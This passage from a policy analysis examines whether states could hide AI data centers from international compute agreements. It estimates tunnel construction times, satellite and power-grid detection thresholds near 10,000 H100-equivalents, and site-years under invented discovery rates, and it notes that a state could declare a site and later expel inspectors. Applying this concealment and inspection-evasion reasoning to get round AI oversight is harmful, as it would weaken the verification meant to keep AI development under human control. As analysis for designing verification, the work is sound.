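If these estimates are right, a one-year head start is long enough to obtain chips for a 100-megawatt site but usually too short to dig the site. Even with dense racks, the median amount of 560 megawatts would need about 660,000 cubic meters of halls, which would take around six and a half years to build as a single site at the slow pace. Six smaller sites could be ready in about three years if different crews dug them at the same time, but the state would then have to keep all six secret.

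Other estimates of how much computing power would escape control are similar, but all the estimates describe the AI Futures Project's plan, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. The 98.5% tracing estimate cited earlier leaves 1.5% untraced. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary, estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could require owners to declare.

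### If legal computing stops advancing

MIRI's draft agreement would stop the race by banning training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and it would require new chips to go to monitored facilities. The 77,000 H100s in the 100 MW example could do that many operations in about five hours. The six-month training run described earlier would be a thousand times the legal limit.

Chipmakers could still release new chips under such an agreement, and some would be much better than the hidden ones. But owners of the new chips could not legally use them for training runs above the limit, so a cheater would only have to exceed that limit and would not need to match the latest hardware. Hidden H100s could still do that many years after the agreement began.

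Hardware might also improve more slowly, since chipmakers would have less reason to invest in better accelerators. By Parshall's figures, a new chip would offer 4.8 times as much computing power per dollar as a five-year-old one at today's pace of improvement, but only 1.3 times as much at the slower pace under a regime like MIRI's.

Suppose a state starts work on a hidden site a year before an agreement freezes the world's total computing power. Owners may replace broken chips but can't add any. The state buys 77,000 H100s before the agreement takes effect and digs at the slow pace, so the site opens 29 months after that date. The chips made up about 0.5% of the world's computing power when the agreement took effect, and because the total is frozen, they still make up about 0.5% when the site opens. With a modest stock of spares, the same is true ten years later.

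A hidden stock of chips might still shrink during a freeze. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* expects untracked computing power to decline over time because hiding chips would become less acceptable, new leaders might decide against it, insiders might leak, and owners might wear out their chips or sell them to buy-back programs. Better intelligence work would add to the losses. These pressures would affect chips in tunnels and ordinary warehouses equally.

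### If legal computing keeps growing

Plan A would allow far more computing than MIRI's draft. Companies would keep building data centers, but inspectors from both countries would monitor them. The two governments would set a limit on how capable AI could be and raise it together. A state with a hidden site could not buy the new chips, so its share of total computing would shrink every year.

The table uses the earlier example of a site that opens 29 months after the agreement. The middle growth rate illustrates a slower expansion, and the last is close to today's pace. Neither is a forecast of growth under Plan A.

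| Time since the agreement began | World total frozen | World total grows 1.5-fold a year | World total grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 29 months (site opens) | 0.5% | 0.19% | 0.055% |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 0.066% | 0.005% |
| 10 years | 0.5% | 0.009% | Under 0.0001% |

At 2.5-fold growth, the chips lose 89% of their share before anyone switches them on in the tunnel. A retrofit that was ready on the first day would avoid this initial loss, but after five years its share would be as small as the tunnel's. Faster construction gives the state more years of computing from the same stock of chips.

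The AI Futures Project relies heavily on this effect. A member of the group said in the discussion that a covert project would advance slowly because it would have so little computing power. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, which is about 200 times as many as the Chinese project has. The group estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

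If that estimate is right, a tunnel that opened two or three years late would moderately delay an already very long project. But the state would also have to keep the same chips running for over ten years, slightly longer than Google's cloud service kept its P100s.

Under Plan A, however, the two countries would pause in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the best human experts and work on making more advanced systems safe. A hidden project could continue past that point. Its small share of computing power would be less of a handicap during the pause, because the legal projects would not be trying to stay ahead of it. If they discovered it, they would still have much more computing power to respond with.

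That reserve of legal computing power is also a risk. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, has criticized Plan A for adding "dry tinder", meaning chips that governments or companies could quickly turn to dangerous research if the rules broke down. But the same reserve makes cheating less attractive to a state with a hidden site, because its rivals could catch up quickly if the agreement collapsed.

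A hardened site might also gain value if the deal failed. Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could respond to a failed deal by destroying the other's data centers. Suppose such an exchange destroyed 99% of the 200 million legal H100-equivalents but left a hidden stock of 500,000 intact. The hidden share of the total would rise from 0.25% to about 20%. But if the legal stock had first grown 2.5-fold a year for five years, the hidden chips would make up only about 0.3% of what survived.

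### Would 100,000 hidden chips matter more without a chip industry?

Participants in the discussion of *AI 2040* disagreed about whether dismantling the chip industry would make a hidden site more or less dangerous. A critic of Plan A suggested destroying many existing AI chips, along with chip factories and the machines that print the smallest circuits. The critic thinks it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, so the collapse of an agreement would be less alarming.

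The project member who replied thought this could be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about covert projects. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage while legal computing kept growing, but it might gain a lot if nobody else had many chips. By 2040, it could have improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research.

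The arithmetic supports this concern. In the scenario, 100,000 hidden H100s would make up 0.05% of computing power at the start of 2029. If governments then destroyed 99% of the legal chips, the hidden ones would make up almost 5% of what remained. They would keep that share for years, since nobody could make replacements quickly.

The critic gave several reasons to worry less:

- The United States and China would probably not cheat, because governments willing to dismantle a whole industry would be genuinely afraid of AI. Few other countries could hide 100,000 chips.
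- The chips would wear out, and the state could not replace them.
- A clever AI would still need factories, robots and weapons to give its owner much power, and others would notice a state building them from almost nothing.
- Plan A would supply those things legally. A state with a secretly trained AI could seize some of its own monitored chips and connect the AI to an existing economy full of robots and drones.

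Another participant objected to the first reason, arguing that each country could gain an advantage from AI more powerful than the agreement allowed, even if both wanted the agreement to hold. If they feared AI more, they would set a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep promises out of honor. In the history of arms control, countries have both kept and broken such promises, so fear of AI alone seems a weak guarantee that they would comply.

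The critic's claim that most AI chips wear out after about five years is also doubtful. The replacement rates given earlier suggest that a state with spares could keep most of them running for much longer.

The critic's point about factories and robots is stronger. A world without advanced industry would limit what a hidden site could achieve, however many of the world's chips the site held. But this limit matters less to a state that wants AI for hacking, codebreaking or designing weapons, since those uses require less new industry.

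The two sides are partly measuring different things. The project member compares the hidden project's computing power with everyone else's, while the critic asks what its owner could do with the resulting AI. Dismantling the industry would clearly help keep the cheater's old chips from becoming outdated, because nobody would be making better ones. It is uncertain whether it would make the hidden site more dangerous overall, and the project member, whose group has modeled such situations, did not think the answer was obvious either way.

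### When better algorithms offset older chips

Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and algorithms may keep improving under either kind of agreement. A hidden site's effective computing power, measured in H100s running the algorithms available when the agreement began, is:

effective computing power = number of H100s × (yearly algorithmic gain)<sup>years</sup>

Nobody knows how fast algorithms would improve under an agreement. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that they have improved threefold a year in recent years. The critic of Plan A doubts that regulators could slow progress by more than half, because they would struggle to judge which new methods were dangerous. At half the recent pace, algorithms would still improve about 1.7-fold a year. In the project member's scenario, a covert project improves its algorithms 10- to 100-fold in a decade, or about 1.3- to 1.6-fold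 a year.

The table applies these rates to 77,000 H100s. The last column shows how long until 5,000 H100s could do a job that needed 77,000 at the start.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Effective H100s after 29 months | Effective H100s after 5 years | Years until 5,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold (tenfold per decade) | 134,000 | 243,000 | 12 |
| 1.58-fold (a hundredfold per decade) | 234,000 | 770,000 | 6 |
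| 1.73-fold (half the recent pace) | 290,000 | 1.2 million | 5 |
| 3-fold (recent pace) | 1.1 million | 19 million | 2.5 |

Even in the slowest case, the site could do about three times as much five years into the agreement as it could at the start. This would help a state build a particular system, but would not help it catch up with rivals who used the same algorithms on more chips.

How much of the gain reached the hidden site would depend on the agreement. Plan A would make AI research public, so a secret project could copy the best methods without discovering them itself. The AI Futures Project therefore wants legal AI to improve mainly through more computing power, which a covert project can't copy. It expects companies to invest less in new algorithms if they have to share them, and it would also regulate the research directly. In a podcast interview described in the discussion, Romeo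 Dean, who helped write the scenario, agreed that slowing work on new algorithms would depend mostly on regulation.

MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, so a hidden project would have less to copy. It would have to rely more on its own researchers and use some of its chips for experiments. But if legal research nearly stopped, even slow progress in secret would put the project ahead.

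A small site may also be unable to benefit from some algorithmic gains. One participant in the discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that it takes large amounts of computing power to make or use the improvements. If so, the effective figures in the table are too high for a site whose stock of chips never grows.

A member of the AI Futures Project warned that covert projects would be much more worrying if an agreement began after AI had started to speed up its own development. A covert project would then start with better algorithms and more capable AI systems to run on its hidden chips, so it would have less work left to do.

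Algorithmic progress makes old hidden chips more useful, but it could also make a large tunnel unnecessary. At the recent pace, 5,000 H100s could do the original job of the 100 MW example two and a half years after the agreement. A slowly dug site begun on the day of the agreement would open about a year later than that. A state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s in an ordinary building. If algorithms improved only tenfold per decade, the state would have to wait 12 years before so small a cluster could do the job, so a tunnel would still give it a long lead.

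## When going underground would be worth the wait

A tunnel makes most sense for a state that wants to run hidden computers for a decade or more, or that expects them to be bombed. A state that wants results within five years would probably do better with an ordinary industrial building, which it could use for years before a tunnel opened. Nobody knows how quickly inspectors would find either site, so the comparison depends heavily on guesses about discovery.

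### Four places to put the computers

The table compares four ways to house the 100 MW example.

| Site | Time to opening | When discovery is most likely | Survival under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tunnel | 20 to 41 months | During digging | Good for the chips, poor for outside power and cooling |
| Retrofit of a mine or bunker | About 12 months if power is available | When inspectors check known sites | The same, if the rock is thick enough |
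| Ordinary industrial building | 18 to 30 months in the United States | After opening | Poor |
| Underwater site | Unknown at this size | During construction and repairs | Poor |

Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state is less likely to build underwater than underground, and that a disguised industrial building would be the easiest option of all. Most of their evidence concerns the first conclusion. They found that power and cooling would be manageable for an underwater site with 100,000 H100s, since undersea cables already carry a gigawatt or more. Repairs would be much harder. Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need about one technician visit a year, or 13 visits a day for the 100 MW example.

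An underwater project would also depend on a few shipyards and ships that outsiders can watch. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need the same kind of pressure-resistant hull as an underwater site. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables the site would need. The largest recent project that Teague and colleagues list, off Shanghai, was drawing only 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and is not fully submerged.

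A finished underwater site would be hard to find. In most open coastal waters, its heat would change the surface temperature by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. An underwater microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to pick up the hum of the site's transformers, which would be hard to distinguish from that of a ship or a wind farm. Teague and colleagues call these order-of-magnitude estimates, and their figure for the noise could be wrong by 15 decibels either way.

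Their case for industrial buildings is much shorter. They argue that the construction, deliveries and staff would attract little attention, but they don't estimate how often inspectors would find such a building. They also think finished sites on land may be easier to detect than finished underwater ones. Their evidence for ranking underwater sites last is fairly strong, but their order for the other two is closer to informed opinion.

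Parshall's work suggests that an ordinary building would be a poor place to hide a very large site. Parshall considers 20,000 H100s that draw 32 megawatts with cooling and share an electricity meter with a bigger customer, and assumes the extra load would be noticeable unless that customer used at least five times as much power. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much, and all belong to heavily documented industries such as oil refining, steel and chipmaking. The 100 MW example needs about 160 megawatts with cooling, so by the same rule its host would have to use at least 800 megawatts.

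Parshall's method relies on trustworthy grid data and leaves out off-grid sites that produce their own power. It is reasonable to trust the data when a government is looking for private cheaters, but there is much less reason to trust it if the government itself is cheating.

### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders could detect most data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. They cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult. The 100 MW example, with 77,000 H100s, is near the top of that range.

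The figure of 10,000 comes from a single test of a computer program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be lower.

Cooling is another reason to expect a limit somewhere near 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data center needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a tower beside such a small building looks odd. A 1-megawatt data center can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

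Recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than knowing which picture to check. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific buildings. However, Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and an intelligence agency could search much more thoroughly.

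Sales records give only a very loose upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is enough for 13 sites like the 100 MW example, so chip counts alone cannot rule out a hidden site of that size. The upper end of their range, 100,000, is a judgment about how hard it would be to hide chips, and they say they did not investigate deliberate concealment enough.

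Koopmanschap and Barten's figures will also need updating as chips improve, because they assume 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. A 10-megawatt site would have 10,000 H100-equivalents at that rate, but about 27,000 with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Satellites and power meters detect the effects of electricity use, so a site too small to detect reliably could do nearly three times as much computing as the figures assume.

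None of this physical evidence comes from underground sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that some methods of finding underground construction may not, on their own, distinguish a data center from other underground structures. Baker and colleagues would rely more on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work, and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. They note that a whistleblower program's success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A tunnel needs mining crews as well as electricians and technicians, and the miners would have to keep the secret for years before the site did any computing.

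### A calculation with invented discovery rates

A simple model shows how much a state loses by waiting if it might be caught at any time. All the discovery rates below are invented, because no published evidence supports a particular number.

Suppose an ordinary building opens after 1.5 years and has a discovery rate of 0.25 a year, so inspectors have a 22% chance each year of finding it if they haven't already. A tunnel opens after 5 years, somewhat later than the slow case with a ground survey, and has a discovery rate of 0.10, or roughly a 10% chance each year. Both rates apply from the first day of construction, and discovery ends the project. A site-year is one year of secret operation.

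expected site-years = (e<sup>−rT</sup> − e<sup>−rH</sup>) ÷ r

Here r is the discovery rate, T is the number of years until opening, and H is the number of years that the state cares about. Over ten years, the results are:

- building: (0.687 − 0.082) ÷ 0.25 = 2.4 site-years
- tunnel: (0.607 − 0.368) ÷ 0.10 = 2.4 site-years

Over ten years, the tunnel and the building yield almost the same number of site-years. The tunnel is much more likely to stay secret for the whole period (37% against 8%), but it spends half of that time under construction. Over five years, the building yields 1.6 site-years and the tunnel none.

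The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Building | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten years) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| The state cares about five years | 1.6 | 0 |
| The state cares about fifteen years | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| The tunnel opens after 41 months | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| The tunnel's discovery rate is 0.25 until it opens | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| The building's discovery rate is 0.15 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| The building's discovery rate is 0.40 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
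| Both rates rise by 0.10 because of insiders or chip records | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| The tunnel runs for two more years after discovery | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Both sites are ready when an agreement begins, and discovery matters only after that | 3.7 | 6.3 |

The discovery rate during construction is probably the most important of these assumptions. Digging requires many workers and produces a lot of broken rock, so a tunnel may be easier to find before it opens than afterward. If the tunnel's discovery rate during its five years of construction matched the building's, it would yield less than half as many site-years.

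Risks that apply to both types of site also favor the faster option. An insider could reveal either project, and investigators could trace the chips to either one. The tunnel faces these risks for five years before it produces anything.

Retrofitting an existing mine or bunker does well in this model. If the retrofit opened after one year and had the tunnel's discovery rate, it would yield 5.4 site-years over ten years. Even with the building's higher discovery rate, it would yield 2.8, slightly more than either alternative. But few mines and bunkers are suitable, and inspectors would already know about many of them.

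Whether the building or the tunnel is better also depends on how long the state's job takes. The training run described earlier, which takes about six months on the example's H100s, has a 61% chance of finishing before discovery in the building and a 58% chance in the tunnel. It would finish three and a half years earlier in the building, so the building is clearly better. For a job that takes five years, the chances are 20% in the building and 37% in the tunnel.

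So far, the model has counted every site-year equally, which suits a job of fixed size or a world where total computing power does not grow. A state that wants to keep up with its rivals would value later years less. Suppose it buys all its chips on the first day, and each year of operation counts in proportion to the site's share of the world's computing power. If the world's total grew 1.5-fold a year, the building would be worth about four times as much as the tunnel over ten years. At 2.5-fold growth, the ratio would be about 25.

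Parshall cites a rule from the mathematics of inspections, under which a rational state would cheat only if its chance of being caught is less than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. With the invented rates, inspectors would find the building within ten years 92% of the time and the tunnel 63% of the time. The gain would have to be more than 11 times the penalty to justify the building, but only 1.7 times to justify the tunnel. The rule is too strict here because it assumes that a state gains nothing if it is caught, and either site might finish its work before inspectors find it.

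### Protection as an open reason to dig

Hiding protects a site only until its enemies find it, while thick rock still helps afterwards. The calculation above covers only hiding, but attacks on data centers in 2026 gave states a reason to build underground that had nothing to do with cheating.

An ordinary data center can be slow to recover from an attack. More than six months after Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in March, repairs were still under way and Amazon was telling customers to move to other regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The company gave no date for reopening. Cruise missiles had also hit the Bahrain site since the first attack, and Iranian state media claimed they had destroyed it. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, calls the March strikes deliberate and targeted,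 but argues that they failed to end the region's AI ambitions.

The attacks later spread beyond the Gulf. In October, Ukrainian drones took out three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Within weeks, Russia's largest internet provider, Rostelecom, was planning underground data centers and discussing a joint project with the mining company Nornickel, according to company sources who spoke to a Russian business newspaper (Meduza, *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers*, 2026).

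A tunnel is one of the slowest ways to protect a data center. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) cites a Kansas bunker developer who expects an underground data center to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface. This fits the 41 months in the slow case. The developer also says an underground bunker costs about twice as much to build as a surface facility.

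Protecting a surface site with walls and blast-proof panels is quicker than digging. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports an estimate, from a company that sells such panels, that this adds 5% to 7% to the site's cost, about the same as the 6% premium for rock in the low case. Panels could stop fragments and perhaps small drones, but they would be far less useful against a cruise missile.

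The Emirati government is also considering spreading its AI campus over several sites and defending them with interceptors and jamming equipment, according to The Straits Times. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in another region. That would also save a trained AI model, but it would not replace destroyed accelerators. If an agreement prevented the owner from buying more, the loss could be permanent, so there is a stronger case for protecting chips than data.

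The protection rock provides has limits too. In June 2025, American aircraft hit Iran's Fordow plant with bombs designed for deeply buried targets. An attacker could also shut down an underground data center without reaching its halls, by destroying the power lines or cooling equipment outside. The chips would probably survive, though, and the owner could restart them after repairs.

Secrecy alone seems to be weak protection for a large site. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of what they said was the location of Stargate UAE, the first part of the Emirati campus. The location was not public at the time, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near an air base used by American troops.

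### How a state could misuse a declared site

A state could build a hardened data center, declare it, obey an agreement for years and then expel the inspectors. It would already have the chips, power and cooling, so it could start forbidden work at once. The discovery rates in the model would not apply, because the site would have been declared from the beginning.

The same thing could happen at a surface site, but other countries could more easily threaten to destroy it. This matters most for agreements that rely on such threats, as Plan A does. A country with its computers under a mountain would have less to fear from breaking the deal, even if it had put them there to protect them from somebody else.

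Undeclared computing at a declared site is another risk. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to account for all the work done at known data centers. Parshall suggests that power meters inside a declared site, combined with grid records, could put a tight upper bound on the undeclared computing there. Grid records would be less useful if the site had its own power plant.

Data centers on military land with their own power may become common for ordinary reasons. According to *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026), the Army offered private developers land at nine bases in November 2026 and asked them to build power plants along with the data centers. The offer is public and is not evidence of cheating. But if many countries did the same, inspectors would have less reason to treat a military site with its own power as suspicious.

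### Why a tunnel now reveals less about its owner's plans

Before 2026, few states had a pressing reason to put AI computers under a mountain, so a state that did so would have had to explain why. Now it can cite events in the Gulf. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five cheating states and five honest ones were each digging one such site. Cheaters would own half of the sites. If fear of drones led another 40 honest states to dig one each, cheaters would own only one in ten, and inspectors would have 50 sites to check instead of ten.

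Honest states may also want to keep their sites secret. *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Russia is considering both camouflage and underground construction as defenses against Ukrainian drones. Inspectors looking for forbidden AI work could easily mistake such precautions for cheating. An honest government might also hesitate to declare its data centers, because an enemy could use a list of their locations to choose targets.

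A state's response to a request for inspection is better evidence of its intentions than the tunnel itself. Rock protects a site even when its location is known, so a state that mainly wants protection can admit inspectors without losing much of it. But a state may refuse for an honest reason, such as military work in the same halls, and a state that plans to expel inspectors later has good reason to admit them at first.
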